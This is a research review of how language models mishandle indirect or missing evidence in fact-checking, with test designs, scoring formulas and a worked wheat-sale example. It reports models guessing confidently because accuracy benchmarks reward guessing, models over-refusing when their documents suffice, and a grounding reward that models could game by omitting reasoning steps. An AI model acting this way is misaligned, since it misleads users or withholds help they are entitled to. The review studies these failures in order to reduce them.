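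One error can be traced to a number that was the only thing a claim and a substitute passage had in common. The claim was that being vegan for a year saves 365 animals. The passage, about an unrelated news story, reported that a statement had come from "a prank website called React 365". Both single models abstained. The researchers also tested a procedure in which model calls propose quotations for or against a claim, a program checks that the quotations are genuine, and another model call, the auditor, decides what each quotation establishes. The 9B auditor accepted the React 365 passage as proof that the claim was false.

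This procedure required a genuine quotation for every verdict. With the 9B model in every role, it still gave definite verdicts on 38 of the 300 claims, only slightly fewer than the 43 from the 9B model alone. With the 27B model as auditor, the number fell to 25.

### Caution is not the same as discernment

The 27B model gave half as many definite verdicts as the 9B model when the evidence was missing, but it also gave fewer when the evidence was there. For example, one claim was that two named men had been sentenced to eight months in jail for throwing bacon at a mosque. The annotators' passage reported the attack and the jail sentences but not the men's names. The reference label was "supported". The 9B model gave that answer and called the missing names a minor gap, while the 27B model answered "not enough information".

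Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how people detect faint signals, offers a way to separate reluctance from discernment. Its measure is

d′ = z(H) − z(F),

where H is the share of definite verdicts with the evidence, F is the share without it, and z converts a share into a distance from the middle of a normal curve, in standard deviations. A model that abstains more often but discerns no better has a lower H and a lower F, and about the same d′. The table's figures give a d′ of 1.52 for the 9B model and 1.44 for the 27B model. By this measure, the larger model was more reluctant and no better at telling the two situations apart. Pavlíček and colleagues reach a similar conclusion without this calculation. They also developed the prompts with the 9B model, which may have favoured it.

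The study doesn't test close proxy sources, because annotators had written the substitute passages for other claims. A trade agreement is easier to mistake for evidence of a wheat sale than a passage about React 365 is for evidence about animals. The 45 claims labeled "not enough information" come closer to such a test, because annotators collected passages for those claims and still could not settle them. With these passages in the packet, the 9B model failed to answer "not enough information" on 12 of the 45 claims (27%) and the 27B model on 7 (16%). Those rates are about twice the rates at which the models gave definite verdicts when the direct evidence was withheld. The numbers are small, and some of the failures may be unusable replies rather than definite verdicts.

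### When the passages are on the right subject

The companion study of where errors arise has stronger evidence about related passages. Pavlíček and colleagues traced the evidence for 293 claims from the search to the final verdict, again with the 9B model. One hundred claims came from AVeriTeC and 193 from FEVER and FEVER 2.0, two collections of claims about facts in Wikipedia.

The researchers first limited the search to small stores of annotated evidence, where it could hardly fail. The system still got 78 of the 293 claims wrong. Of these, 62 had annotated evidence. In 56 of the 62, the model had the complete evidence in its packet, so a better search program could not have corrected the error.

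Many of the errors are the opposite of the wheat mistake. In 33 cases, the system answered "not enough information" even though the complete evidence was there and the reference label was "supported" or "refuted". The model itself abstained in 15 of these cases. In the other 18, it gave a different verdict, which an automatic validation rule overturned. One such rule, which checked claims about who had said what, misread "states" in "35% of revenue goes to states" as a verb of speech.

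The remaining 16 errors were on the 65 Wikipedia claims labeled "not enough information". For 39 of these claims, the small store contained nothing on the subject. For the other 26, it contained sentences that annotators had chosen for a related claim. The researchers later repeated the whole test with a store of 5.4 million Wikipedia pages.

| What the search could find | "Not enough information" claims | Wrong answers |
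|---|---|---|
| Small store, nothing on the subject | 39 | 1 (3%) |
| Small store, sentences for a related claim | 26 | 15 (58%) |
| All of Wikipedia | 65 | 51 (78%) |

Of the 51 errors with all of Wikipedia, 48 were verdicts of "supported" or "refuted". But on the 128 Wikipedia claims that had annotated evidence, the system got 101 right with both the small stores and the full one. Pages on the right subject therefore seem to have led the model to decide claims that it had left open when it had no text about them.

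Of these results, this one comes closest to measuring proxy sources, but the researchers didn't design it to do that. The first two rows of the table cover different claims. Some definite verdicts in the last row may be justified, because a page the annotators never saw could settle a claim they left open. The researchers had also used all 293 claims while developing the system.

### Silence is not refutation

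Scoring such a test requires a rule for documents that don't mention the event. Usually, a document refutes a claim only if its text is incompatible with the claim. The trade agreement doesn't mention the mill, so it neither confirms nor refutes the sale. Pavlíček and colleagues gave their auditor this rule in the fixed-evidence study. To count as a refutation, a text had to deny the claim or give a conflicting detail, such as a different date or place. Texts that "merely fail to mention" the claim did not count.

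The rule has two apparent exceptions. If the mill isn't on the company's complete list of its March sales, the list refutes the sale, because a complete list would include it. Evidence that a record doesn't exist also directly refutes a claim that it does. A missing record can also lower a claim's probability when a search would probably have found the record, but a model that reads a fixed packet has not searched for anything.

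In *LLMpedia*, Saeed and Razniewski (2026) had models write encyclopedia articles from memory and checked the claims against Wikipedia. For GPT-5 mini, Wikipedia supported 68.4% of the claims, refuted 1.2%, and lacked enough information to judge 30.5%. If the last two groups shared one label, a reader might conclude that almost a third of the claims were false.

Some cases are harder to classify. One FEVER passage describes *Conquest of the Planet of the Apes* as a science-fiction film. The annotators took this to refute the claim that it is a horror film, but the 9B model abstained. A film can belong to both genres, so abstaining was arguably right.

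In four AVeriTeC cases, the evidence showed that a story had started on a satirical or fabricated news site. The reference label was "refuted", but the model abstained because the passages contained nothing about the event itself. A story's origin doesn't prove that the event never happened, but it does remove the reason to believe the story, and most readers would want a fact-checker to call it false. Designers of a new test should avoid such cases or decide in advance how to score them.

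### Verdicts that models could have used

A model can report missing evidence only if it is given a verdict for that, and even then it might not use it. In *Cherry-pick Override*, Xu (2026) gave four models AVeriTeC claims with the annotators' evidence and counted how often the models answered "supported" or "refuted" when the reference label was "not enough information" or "conflicting evidence".

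One conflicting claim was that face masks cause hypoxia, a shortage of oxygen. The evidence generally refuted this for healthy people but included a qualification about patients with lung disease who wear N-95 masks for long periods. A panel of three older models was given both and labelled the claim "refuted", with a mean confidence of 0.96.

| Model | Definite verdict, "not enough information" claims | Definite verdict, "conflicting" claims | "Conflicting" claims, neutral prompt |
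|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 8.6% | 29.3% | 63.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 20.0% | 30.0% | 64.4% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 28.6% | 48.0% | 63.1% |
| Mistral Small 4 | 20.0% | 21.3% | 59.3% |

The first two columns show rates with a detailed prompt, which explained "conflicting evidence", told the models not to pick one side when evidence was mixed, and gave three worked examples. The neutral prompt only named the four verdicts and described each in a few words. Xu therefore treats the rates with the detailed prompt as lower bounds. The rates in the first column are imprecise because AVeriTeC's development set has only 35 "not enough information" claims. On a second set of claims, built from successive versions of Wikipedia articles, the rate for "not enough information" claims was 38% for GPT-5.6 Terra and 42% for Claude Sonnet 5.

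Xu also checked whether the models had failed to see the conflict. In a new conversation, Xu gave each model the same evidence and asked only whether it contained both substantial support and substantial refutation, with a quotation for each. GPT-5.6 Terra identified both sides in 29 of the 44 conflicting cases where it had given a one-sided verdict, and Claude Sonnet 5 did so in 28 of 45. When the evidence was one-sided and the verdict correct, GPT-5.6 Terra reported two sides only 7.5% of the time and Claude Sonnet 5 only 11.6%. The other two models failed the validity checks Xu had set in advance for this question.

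Zhang and colleagues found a similar gap in models that recognised the more reliable source but did not follow it. Asking only whether the evidence is sufficient would miss this gap, so a test also has to check the verdict. However, Xu's question draws attention to the conflict, so a model that sees the conflict when asked may not have noticed it while choosing its verdict.

In another experiment, the models listed the evidence on each side before giving a verdict. Three of the four models then gave fewer one-sided verdicts on claims with conflicting evidence. GPT-5.6 Terra gave 17 fewer unwarranted definite verdicts, but it also made 11 new mistakes by labelling one-sided evidence as conflicting. The share of one-sided evidence it mislabelled this way rose from 9% to 20%. A test without one-sided evidence would not have detected this increase.

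### A test for proxy sources

A tester can turn the wheat sale into a test that directly measures the effect of a proxy source. The tester invents all the names, so that the model can't answer from memory, and first searches for them to make sure they don't belong to real firms. The question might be "Did Tarvel Grain sign a contract in March to sell Ostrick Mill 40,000 tonnes of wheat?" It asks about the signing because "sold in March" is ambiguous.

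Each question has four versions, and each version comes with four documents of similar length. Two of the documents are unrelated to the question and stay the same in every version.

| Version | Third document | Fourth document | Correct verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct record | The contract, signed on 12 March, for 40,000 tonnes | Unrelated | Yes |
| Proxy only | An agreement between the two firms' countries that lowers the duty on wheat | Unrelated | Not established |
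| Unrelated | Unrelated | Unrelated | Not established |
| Proxy and denial | The same trade agreement | Tarvel Grain's statement that it signed no contract with Ostrick Mill in March | No |

The proxy-only version differs from each of the others by one document, so the tester can attribute a consistent difference in the verdicts to that document. The tester shuffles the documents and starts a new conversation for every version. A full test also needs other subjects, because a model might handle trade agreements well and still treat an invitation as proof that someone attended, or a budget as proof that someone was paid.

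For each version, the model gives three things:

- a verdict of "yes", "no" or "not established"
- the probability that the event took place
- the sentence that establishes the verdict, copied exactly, or "none"

A program checks that the sentence the model copied is in the packet. Someone who sees only the question and that sentence then decides whether the sentence answers the question. In the version with only proxy evidence, no sentence can establish a "yes", but the one the model copies may show what misled it.

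In the proxy-only version, the right probability depends on how common such sales are, so there is no single correct value. But evaluators can compare the model's probability with the one it gives when all the documents are unrelated. Suppose the model gives 5% with the unrelated documents and 30% with the trade agreement. Its odds have risen from 5:95 to 30:70, so it has treated the agreement as evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 8, compared with 1.5 in the earlier example. This comparison can reveal a model that overrates the agreement but still chooses "not established".

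Stated confidence doesn't reliably identify the wrong verdicts, though. In Xu's panel, it averaged 0.90 for one-sided verdicts on conflicting claims and 0.93 for correct verdicts on one-sided claims. The probability that a model assigns internally to its verdict word is no better a guide when the model writes out its reasoning first. In the one model Xu tested this way, the median probability was 1.000 because the reasoning had already determined the verdict word.

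### Scoring the test

Suppose a model takes the test with 200 questions. It answers "yes" 190 times with the direct record (95%), 80 times with only the proxy (40%) and 10 times with unrelated documents (5%). Two differences summarise these results:

discrimination = 95% − 40% = 55 points

proxy effect = 40% − 5% = 35 points

Discrimination measures how much more often the model answers "yes" when it has the contract than when it has only the trade agreement. The proxy effect measures how much more often it answers "yes" with only the agreement than with irrelevant documents. With 200 independent questions, the 95% margin of error for the proxy effect is about 7 percentage points either way. The margin would be larger if the questions were variations on a few templates.

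The next table compares this model with four others, assuming for simplicity that every answer other than "yes" is "not established". Accuracy is the equally weighted average over the first three versions.

| Model | "Yes", direct record | "Yes", proxy only | "Yes", unrelated | Discrimination | Proxy effect | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Example | 95% | 40% | 5% | 55 | 35 | 83.3% |
| Reluctant | 60% | 5% | 5% | 55 | 0 | 83.3% |
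| Always "not established" | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0 | 0 | 66.7% |
| Always "yes" | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0 | 0 | 33.3% |
| Careful | 95% | 5% | 5% | 90 | 0 | 95.0% |

The example model and the reluctant model have the same accuracy and discrimination, but they make different errors. The example model reports sales based on trade agreements, while the reluctant model misses four in ten contracts.

A model that always abstains gets two-thirds of the answers right without reading anything, and would score 100% if the test left out the direct records. Its proxy effect is zero, so a low proxy effect alone shouldn't be enough to pass. A reasonable standard would require a model to answer "yes" to at least 90% of the direct records, show a proxy effect of no more than 5 points, and answer "no" to at least 90% of the denials. These thresholds are a choice, and the tester should set them before seeing any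 results.

Accuracy also depends on the mix of questions. If 180 of the 200 questions came with a direct record and 20 with just a proxy, the example model would get 171 of the first group and 12 of the second right, for an overall accuracy of 91.5%. Grading answers against what really happened would be even worse. If 80% of the sales in the proxy-only questions had taken place, a model that always answered "yes" would score 80% on those questions, while a careful model that answered "not established" would score zero.

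The version with a denial tests whether direct evidence overrides the proxy. It also provides a comparison for the version with unrelated documents. If a model answers "no" about as often in both, it is treating missing evidence as a denial.

Testers should run each version more than once, because a small difference between two models could disappear in a second run. When Pavlíček and colleagues repeated one of their runs with identical requests and settings, the 9B model changed its verdict on 20 of 293 claims. Xu ran gpt-oss-120b through two hosting services, and the verdicts differed on 22% of claims.

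### Errors in the labels and the judges

In the wheat test, the tester wrote the documents and so knows the right verdicts. Most tests instead rely on people or a model judge to decide what the evidence supports, and mistakes in their judgments change the results.

Xu had two reviewers independently label the same 20 claims using a written rubric, and they agreed on only 10. One reviewer thought the conflict should be left unresolved for three claims and the other for two, with no claims in common. In a separate reading, 9 of the 20 claims were too vague to check, often because they gave no date or used a word such as "unfair". Xu did not complete the planned larger review, so the study's rates measure how often the models departed from AVeriTeC's labels, which may be wrong.

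Model judges do much the same job as the fact-checking models in these studies, and they can label a claim "refuted" when the evidence doesn't address it. Saeed and Razniewski had a person check 99 verdicts from their judge, GPT-4.1 nano, 33 for each label. The annotator agreed with about nine in ten of the "supported" and "insufficient" verdicts but found only 24 refuted claims, so at least 9 of the judge's 33 "refuted" verdicts were wrong by the annotator's count. Such errors have little effect on the share of supported claims, but they would distort a test of whether models can tell missing evidence from contradicting evidence. As in MirageBench, there was only one human annotator.

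A model's verdict can contradict its own reasoning. One FEVER claim was that Labor Day is incapable of honouring workers' contributions to the country's prosperity. The 9B model found the sentence that refutes this and concluded that the claim was refuted, but then entered "supported" as its verdict. A program that reads only the verdict would record the wrong answer. Pavlíček and colleagues gave ten models the same passages and found similar contradictions in eight of the models.

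A second model judge doesn't necessarily provide an independent check. In the fixed-evidence study, Pavlíček and colleagues compared the 27B Qwen model with Gemma 4, a model from a different developer. Both were wrong on 124 claims, and on 115 of these they gave the same wrong verdict.

When models disagree with a human label, the label is sometimes wrong. In *Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?*, Atasoy, Mutlu and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash look for unsupported statements in news summaries from two datasets. Two people then reviewed cases where the models and the dataset's label did not all agree. When the models agreed with each other but not with the label, the reviewers sided with the models in 15 of 21 cases from one dataset and 55 of 63 from the other.

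These figures probably overstate how often the labels were wrong. The reviewers, two of the paper's authors, saw the models' explanations before deciding, and a fluent explanation can persuade people even when it's mistaken. But they did not review cases where both models agreed with the label, so any error shared by the models and the label remains.

A fairer review would hide the models' verdicts and explanations, include some of the cases where everyone agreed, and report the reviewers' agreement separately for each label. The wheat packets could also test the judges. If a judge given the proxy-only packet marks the claim that Tarvel Grain signed the contract as supported, its scores for other models' citations are probably too high.

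## Why models overstate indirect evidence, and what reduces it

The wheat packets can show that a model overrates a trade agreement as evidence, but not why. Researchers have blamed this on the patterns that models learn in training, the way tests score answers, the people who rate answers, and the wording of questions. The evidence is uneven, and much of it comes from questions that models answered from memory rather than from documents.

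### Patterns that fill the gap

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, ask why a model would produce falsehoods even if its training text contained none. They start from a task that is easier than writing, which is to sort statements into valid ones and errors. Half of the statements come from the training text and half are random plausible errors. A language model can do this sorting if it accepts every statement to which it assigns more than a certain probability. Kalai and colleagues prove that

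error rate in writing ≥ 2 × error rate in sorting − V/E − δ,

where V/E is the number of valid statements divided by the number of errors, and δ measures how far the model's probabilities are from matching its training text. Both are usually small for facts such as birthdays.

A good model can separate correct spellings from incorrect ones almost perfectly, and it seldom misspells a word, because spelling follows patterns. Birthdays don't, so a model that has never seen a person's birthday can't distinguish the right date from the 364 wrong ones. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

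A sale between two particular firms is like a birthday in this respect. But the training text probably contains many sales that follow the same general pattern, in which companies sell round tonnages to mills after governments lower duties. A model can therefore write a convincing sentence about the sale without knowing anything about it.

The theorem is about models after their first stage of training, before developers train them further to be useful. Kalai and colleagues say that their analysis also applies to models that search, which seems right when the search finds nothing relevant. But the analysis doesn't predict that a trade agreement will make a false "yes" more likely than an unrelated document would. MirageBench provides better evidence for that, because models drew more unsupported conclusions about people who fit a stereotype. *EvidenceRL* (Tamo, Lu and colleagues, 2026) also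 reviews studies in which models kept to memorised associations when the documents they were given contradicted those associations.

Such errors are not inevitable. Kalai and colleagues point out that a program would never invent anything if it looked up answers in a fixed database and otherwise replied "I don't know."

### What a test pays for a guess

Developers choose between versions of a model partly by their test scores, and most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an abstention. Suppose the question is how much wheat the company sold the mill in March, and the model thinks there is a 14% chance that 40,000 tonnes is right. Guessing earns 0.14 points on average, while "not established" earns 0. If each error instead costs a point, the guess earns

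0.14 × 1 − 0.86 × 1 = −0.72,

and abstaining is better. More generally, if an error costs L points, a guess is worth making only if its probability of being right is above L/(1 + L).

| Points lost per error | Guess only above | Average score of a 14% guess | Average score of an 86% guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.14 | 0.86 |
| 1 | 50% | −0.72 | 0.72 |
| 3 | 75% | −2.44 | 0.44 |
| 9 | 90% | −7.60 | −0.40 |

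The last column applies if the question is whether the sale took place at all. A model that gives the sale a 14% chance then does best by answering "no", which is right 86% of the time. So the scoring explains why a model would avoid "not established", but not why it would choose "yes". It would choose "yes" only if it overestimated the probability of the sale or if the question didn't allow "no" as an answer.

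Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine give no credit for "I don't know" and one gives partial credit. A later version of the work, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, *Nature*, 2026), describes how such scoring affects a ranking. On SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini answers nearly everything and is wrong more than three-quarters of the time. It still scores slightly higher on accuracy than GPT-5-mini, which abstains often and makes far fewer errors.

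They also tried a simple fix on four larger models. Each model answered a question twice and then judged whether its two answers agreed. If they did, it gave the first answer. Otherwise, it abstained. Each error rate in the table is the difference between two published scores, so it may be off by about a point because of rounding.

| Model | Right answers without the fix | Right answers with it | Errors without the fix | Errors with it |
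|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 61% | 28% | 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 42% | 44% | 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 36% | 47% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 34% | 30% | 20% |

The fix removed between a third and two-thirds of the errors, yet every model would fall in a ranking based on accuracy.

Stating the penalty in the prompt helped too. With one point lost per error, GPT-5's average score rose from 0.05 to 0.18 when the prompt described the scoring, and to 0.30 when the researchers added the fix. But *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* reports that without the fix, all four models scored below zero when the penalty was 3 or 9 points, which is worse than never answering. Telling a model the penalty therefore doesn't make it good at judging how likely it is to be wrong.

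These results show that accuracy scores discourage developers from adopting a remedy. They don't show that the scores caused the guessing. Testing that would require training two copies of a model under different scoring rules. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a summary for general readers, accepts that evaluations do not directly cause hallucinations but argues that they encourage guessing.

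### Raters and leading questions

Developers also train models on ratings that people or other models give to whole answers. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) argues that this teaches models to sound confident and fluent, because answers that sound that way tend to get high ratings, and that using models as judges makes the problem worse. Tamo and colleagues cite research that reaches a similar conclusion about human ratings. A rater in a hurry might well prefer the original wheat answer, which is complete and has three citations, to one in which the model admits failure.

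This is mostly argument, however, and some evidence points the other way. Kalai and colleagues cite work in which training on human ratings reduced certain falsehoods, such as conspiracy theories. To test this directly, researchers could show raters a confident wheat answer and a careful one of the same length, and compare which one they choose before and after they open the sources.

Questions can also presuppose that an event happened. "When did the company deliver the 40,000 tonnes it sold to the mill?" prompts a model to give a date, but to answer properly the model has to reject part of the question. A grader may need instructions that allow this. The instructions in *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* (2026) count pointing out a problem in the question as a form of abstention.

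The closest measurements concern claims made earlier in a conversation. In *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?* (2026), a confident earlier statement by the assistant lowered abstention on neutral evidence by 31.9 percentage points for Gemma and 6.7 for gpt-oss. An insistent user raised abstention for some models, by 41.3 points for gpt-oss and 21.1 for Qwen3.5. The insistent user also asked the model to confirm the claim, so the models may simply have replied that they couldn't confirm it.

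If the first result holds more widely, it matters for research agents because they read their own earlier notes. An agent that has written that the sale took place may be less likely to conclude later that nobody has established it.

### Rewarding agreement with the evidence

Prompts are the cheapest remedy, and an instruction to stay within the evidence or a principle for weighing sources can help, as can changes to a model's internal features. EvidenceRL instead trains the model to rely on its evidence. Tamo and colleagues tested it mainly on heart diagnoses, using hospital records of 3,700 intensive-care cases for training and 1,000 for testing. The training works as follows:

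1. The model reads a case and writes several responses. Each contains its reasoning and five ranked diagnoses.
2. A program gives a response one point if it has the required format.
3. The response earns up to one point for correctness, which is the share of its diagnoses that closely match a recorded diagnosis in meaning.
4. It earns up to two points for grounding. A separate model compares the reasoning with one section of the record at a time, such as the physical exam, always together with the patient's main complaint and history. For each section, it calculates the probability that the text entails the reasoning minus the probability that the text contradicts it.
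5. The program keeps whichever of these differences is furthest from zero, positive or negative, and converts it from a scale of −1 to 1 into a score of 0 to 2.
6. Training makes responses that score above the average for the case more likely, and the others less likely.

If g is the difference that the program keeps, the total is

reward = format + correctness + (g + 1).

The next table shows the results for the test cases. F1 is an accuracy score that combines how many of the model's top three diagnoses were right with how many of the patient's diagnoses they covered. Grounding is the average of g, multiplied by 100. The last two columns give the share of diagnoses that were both right and well grounded (g above 0.5).

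| Model | F1 before | F1 after | Grounding before | Grounding after | Right and grounded before | Right and grounded after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 37.0 | 54.5 | 47.6 | 78.7 | 31.8% | 61.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 38.2 | 53.9 | 21.3 | 61.1 | 27.4% | 55.3% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 44.2 | 46.8 | 36.3 | 56.0 | 35.1% | 42.4% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 46.5 | 49.3 | 23.5 | 40.5 | 31.0% | 38.0% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 52.2 | 54.9 | 39.0 | 48.4 | 39.1% | 44.4% |

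Every model improved, though the Gemma models gained much less. On a smaller test of 173 bar exam questions, Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy hardly changed (57.3% to 60.7%, with a 9-point margin of error), but the share of its right answers that had well-grounded reasoning rose from 32.8% to 67.6%.

The gain in accuracy came from the reward for correctness. When Tamo and colleagues trained the smallest Llama without the grounding reward, its F1 was 57.5, three points higher than with it. But the grounding reward raised average grounding across all the sections from 56.4 to 77.0. Simply training models on good examples did much worse. It reduced Gemma-3-27B's average grounding from 37.1 to 1.2, apparently because the model learned to imitate the format of a cited answer without its substance.

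A model trained against an automatic scorer may learn to produce whatever that scorer rates highly. Tamo and colleagues therefore checked the results with a different entailment model. The share of right and grounded diagnoses still rose for all five models, but by only 1 to 16 points, compared with 5 to 30 on the original scorer. They suggest that the second scorer was weaker because it lacked medical training. That may partly explain the smaller gains, but they are still the safer estimate.

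### What this reward would miss in the wheat case

The grounding score applies to the reasoning, not to the final answer. Suppose a developer used the same reward for wheat questions and counted an answer as correct if it matched what had happened. A model could write, "The two countries agreed to lower the duty on wheat," and then answer that the company sold the mill 40,000 tonnes. The trade agreement entails the reasoning, so the response would earn two points for grounding and one for format, plus a fourth if the sale took place. A response with the same reasoning and the answer "not established" would get three points either way, so guessing has no penalty, just as in an ordinary accuracy test.

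If the model added its linking premise to the reasoning, no source would entail the whole text, and the grounding score would probably drop from two points towards one. This reward could therefore teach a model to leave out the linking premise, which is the sentence a reader most needs to see.

Checking one section at a time can also underrate good indirect evidence. The mill's delivery log and the matching payment strongly support the sale together, but neither does alone, so reasoning that combined them could score poorly. Keeping only the strongest result hides disagreement between sources. If one source supports the reasoning at 0.9 and another contradicts it at −0.8, the response scores as if the second source didn't exist.

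These problems follow from the formula, but Tamo and colleagues did not observe them. A developer could reduce them by scoring the final claim against all the sources together and giving credit for "not established" when that is the right verdict.

### Answering again from the sources alone

Diehl and Lim (2026), in *Evidence-Inference Reconstruction*, examine cases in which an agent finds the evidence but reasons badly from it. In one example, the agent had to name the aunt of Humphrey, 2nd Earl of Buckingham. According to the passages, Eleanor de Bohun was his mother and Mary de Bohun was Eleanor's sister. An agent using Reflexion, an existing method that retries a question after written feedback, read both facts but answered with his mother, Eleanor, in all five attempts.

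Their method withholds the agent's notes when the model writes its final answer. The agent first sees only the question and the titles of the available paragraphs. It reads up to six paragraphs, one at a time, and keeps one list of what it still needs to find and another of what it has concluded. A program copies every sentence the agent reads into a separate store that the model can't edit. When the reading ends, a new call to the same model receives the question and the stored sentences, but not the lists or the agent's provisional answer.

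Diehl and Lim tested this on 1,000 questions each from HotpotQA, 2WikiMultiHopQA and MuSiQue, three benchmarks whose questions require facts from more than one paragraph. F1 measures the word overlap between the model's answer and the correct one. "Ordinary agent" means an agent that reads and then answers in the same conversation, and "all paragraphs" means a single call that receives every paragraph.

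| Model and benchmark | Ordinary agent, F1 | Their method, F1 | All paragraphs, F1 | No exact match despite complete evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku 4.5, HotpotQA | 64.4 | 72.6 | 72.1 | 28.6% |
| Haiku 4.5, 2WikiMultiHopQA | 49.7 | 70.2 | 64.6 | 36.8% |
| Haiku 4.5, MuSiQue | 40.8 | 52.0 | 53.5 | 22.0% |
| GPT-4.1 Mini, HotpotQA | 56.2 | 74.1 | 77.1 | 19.2% |
| GPT-4.1 Mini, 2WikiMultiHopQA | 42.1 | 74.9 | 68.7 | 26.5% |
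| GPT-4.1 Mini, MuSiQue | 34.4 | 57.5 | 57.8 | 17.9% |

The method used an average of 4.85 model calls per question, compared with 12.41 for Reflexion and 35.29 for a method that checks each step. Some of the gain over the ordinary agent came from formatting, because the ordinary agent more often produced answers the scoring program couldn't read. On questions where both produced readable answers, the gain was still 3.8 to 30.7 points.

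A second experiment isolates the effect of the fresh call more clearly. The agent searched a set of 5.23 million Wikipedia paragraphs, and Diehl and Lim compared the answer it proposed at the end of its search with the answer from the fresh call. The fresh call raised F1 by 21.2 points for GPT-4.1 Mini and 6.9 points for Haiku 4.5.

For the wheat question, the final call would include the statement that lower duties "will help" grain companies sell wheat, instead of the agent's note that companies already sell it. That removes one way for the error to grow. But the call also includes the question, which contains both firms' names and the amount, so the model could still supply the linking premise itself. The program checks only that the agent has read each sentence it cites, not that the sentence supports the claim. Some answers in the last column of the table may be correct but worded differently,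 though many are probably reasoning errors that the fresh call did not prevent.

Diehl and Lim also used only the answerable questions from MuSiQue, so their results show that a model can answer better from good evidence but leave open whether it would report that evidence was missing. The other limits they mention include testing few models on few benchmarks and running each test only once.

### Recording what supports each claim

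Rasheed, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *From Fluent to Verifiable*, want research agents to keep a record that links each claim to specific evidence. They trace many bad citations to search programs that rank pages by similarity. These programs convert texts into lists of numbers and return the pages whose numbers are closest to the query's. A search for the claim that a treatment works can therefore return both papers that support the claim and papers that contradict it, because they mention the same treatment and disease.

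Rasheed and colleagues call this a mathematical incompatibility that larger models can't fix. That claim seems too strong, since a search program only has to find candidate pages, and another step can judge what those pages support. But it does explain why the trade agreement ranks so highly for the wheat question.

The proposed record has entries for sources, reasoning steps and claims. A source entry includes the exact excerpt, its address and the time. A reasoning entry contains the inference, its type (deduction, induction or synthesis) and the model that made it. Links show whether one entry supports, contradicts, refines or is a prerequisite for another. Supporting links also have a strength from 0 to 1.

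They would judge an agent by four measures:

- the share of claims that a reader can trace back to a source
- the share of citations whose source entails the claim
- the share of conflicts between sources that the agent reports
- the time an expert needs to check a claim

The first measure alone would not catch the wheat mistake, because a reader can trace the claim from the trade agreement through a "synthesis" to the sale. The second would. However, it would also reject the delivery log and the payment, since neither entails the sale. A record needs room for a good inference that falls short of entailment, and for evidence that the agent looked for and didn't find. A wheat answer with separate lines for these could look like this:

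| Part of the answer | Entry |
|---|---|
| Question | Did the company sell the mill 40,000 tonnes of wheat in March? |
| Verdict | Not established |
| Stated | The trade agreement lowers the duty on wheat between the two countries. The export figures give the country's total wheat exports for March. In a news report, a minister hopes for large grain deals this spring. |
| Inferred | The agreement and the totals make the sale somewhat more likely, but it remains unlikely, at roughly 14%. |
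| Linking premise | Firms like these make such a sale in about 5% of months, and the agreement and high exports are together about three times as likely in a month with the sale as in one without it. Both figures are assumptions. |
| Missing | No source names the company or the mill. A contract or an invoice would settle the question. We have not searched the company's sales announcements or found any record of earlier dealings between the two firms. |

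With the delivery log and the payment, the same form would allow a much stronger answer. The "stated" line would be that 40,000 tonnes arrived at the mill in March from an unnamed seller, and that the mill paid the company the March price of exactly that amount. The "inferred" line would be that the company very probably sold the wheat. The linking premise would be that the payment was for this delivery, and the missing item would be a document that names both the seller and the cargo.

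Rasheed and colleagues illustrate their measures with a constructed example, so there is no experimental evidence yet that such records make agents more accurate. A model could also choose its answer first and fill in the record afterwards, though a reader could still check each line.

### The cost of too much caution

Doctors, intelligence analysts and investigators ask questions because no document states the answer. A patient's notes may list chest pain, an abnormal heart trace and a blood test result, and the doctor needs to know what could explain them. A model that only repeated the notes would stay within the evidence but would be almost useless to the doctor.

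Some models already abstain when they shouldn't. *LIT-RAGBench* (2026) measured how often models declined questions even though their documents contained enough information. The rate was 25.9% for Claude Sonnet 4, 21.3% for Llama-3.1-8B and 12.0% for Qwen3-235B in its thinking version. Claude Sonnet 4's tendency to abstain did help when documents contradicted each other. It detected every contradiction and correctly abstained, while many other models relied on one of the sources.

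In the fact-checking study of 300 claims, Pavlíček and colleagues found that, when given the evidence, the smaller Qwen model was right on 186 claims and the larger one, which abstained more often, on only 156. Their procedure with proposers and an auditor, used alone, was right on 153 to 164 claims because it abstained on almost half of them.

The procedure worked better as a second opinion, where its definite verdicts replaced the smaller model's own and the model's other verdicts stood. This raised the total from 186 to 195, but asking the same model five times and taking the majority verdict gave 196 at a similar cost. Across the models tested, the second opinion also overturned four or five of every hundred correct verdicts. Developers who want fewer unsupported claims should therefore compare an elaborate checking procedure with simple repetition before paying for it.

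The right amount of caution depends on how bad an error would be. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026), GPT-4o abstained half the time when its estimated chance of being right was about 77%. By the earlier formula, that threshold would suit an exam that deducts about 3.3 points for an error. It would be too strict for a doctor choosing the next medical test, who would want to know about a diagnosis that is 70% likely and its main alternatives.

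Training a model to abstain doesn't reliably teach it this kind of judgement. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) reviews work in which abstention learned in one domain transferred poorly to others, and in which further training weakened it.

Asking a model for a probability means it doesn't have to choose between guessing and not answering. The Brier score, long used for weather forecasts, is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event occurred and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. If sales like this one happen 14% of the time, a model that always answers "yes" scores 0.86 on average, one that always answers "no" scores 0.14, and one that always answers "14%" scores 0.12. The honest estimate therefore scores best, but only slightly better than "no". A grader would still have to check the citations separately.
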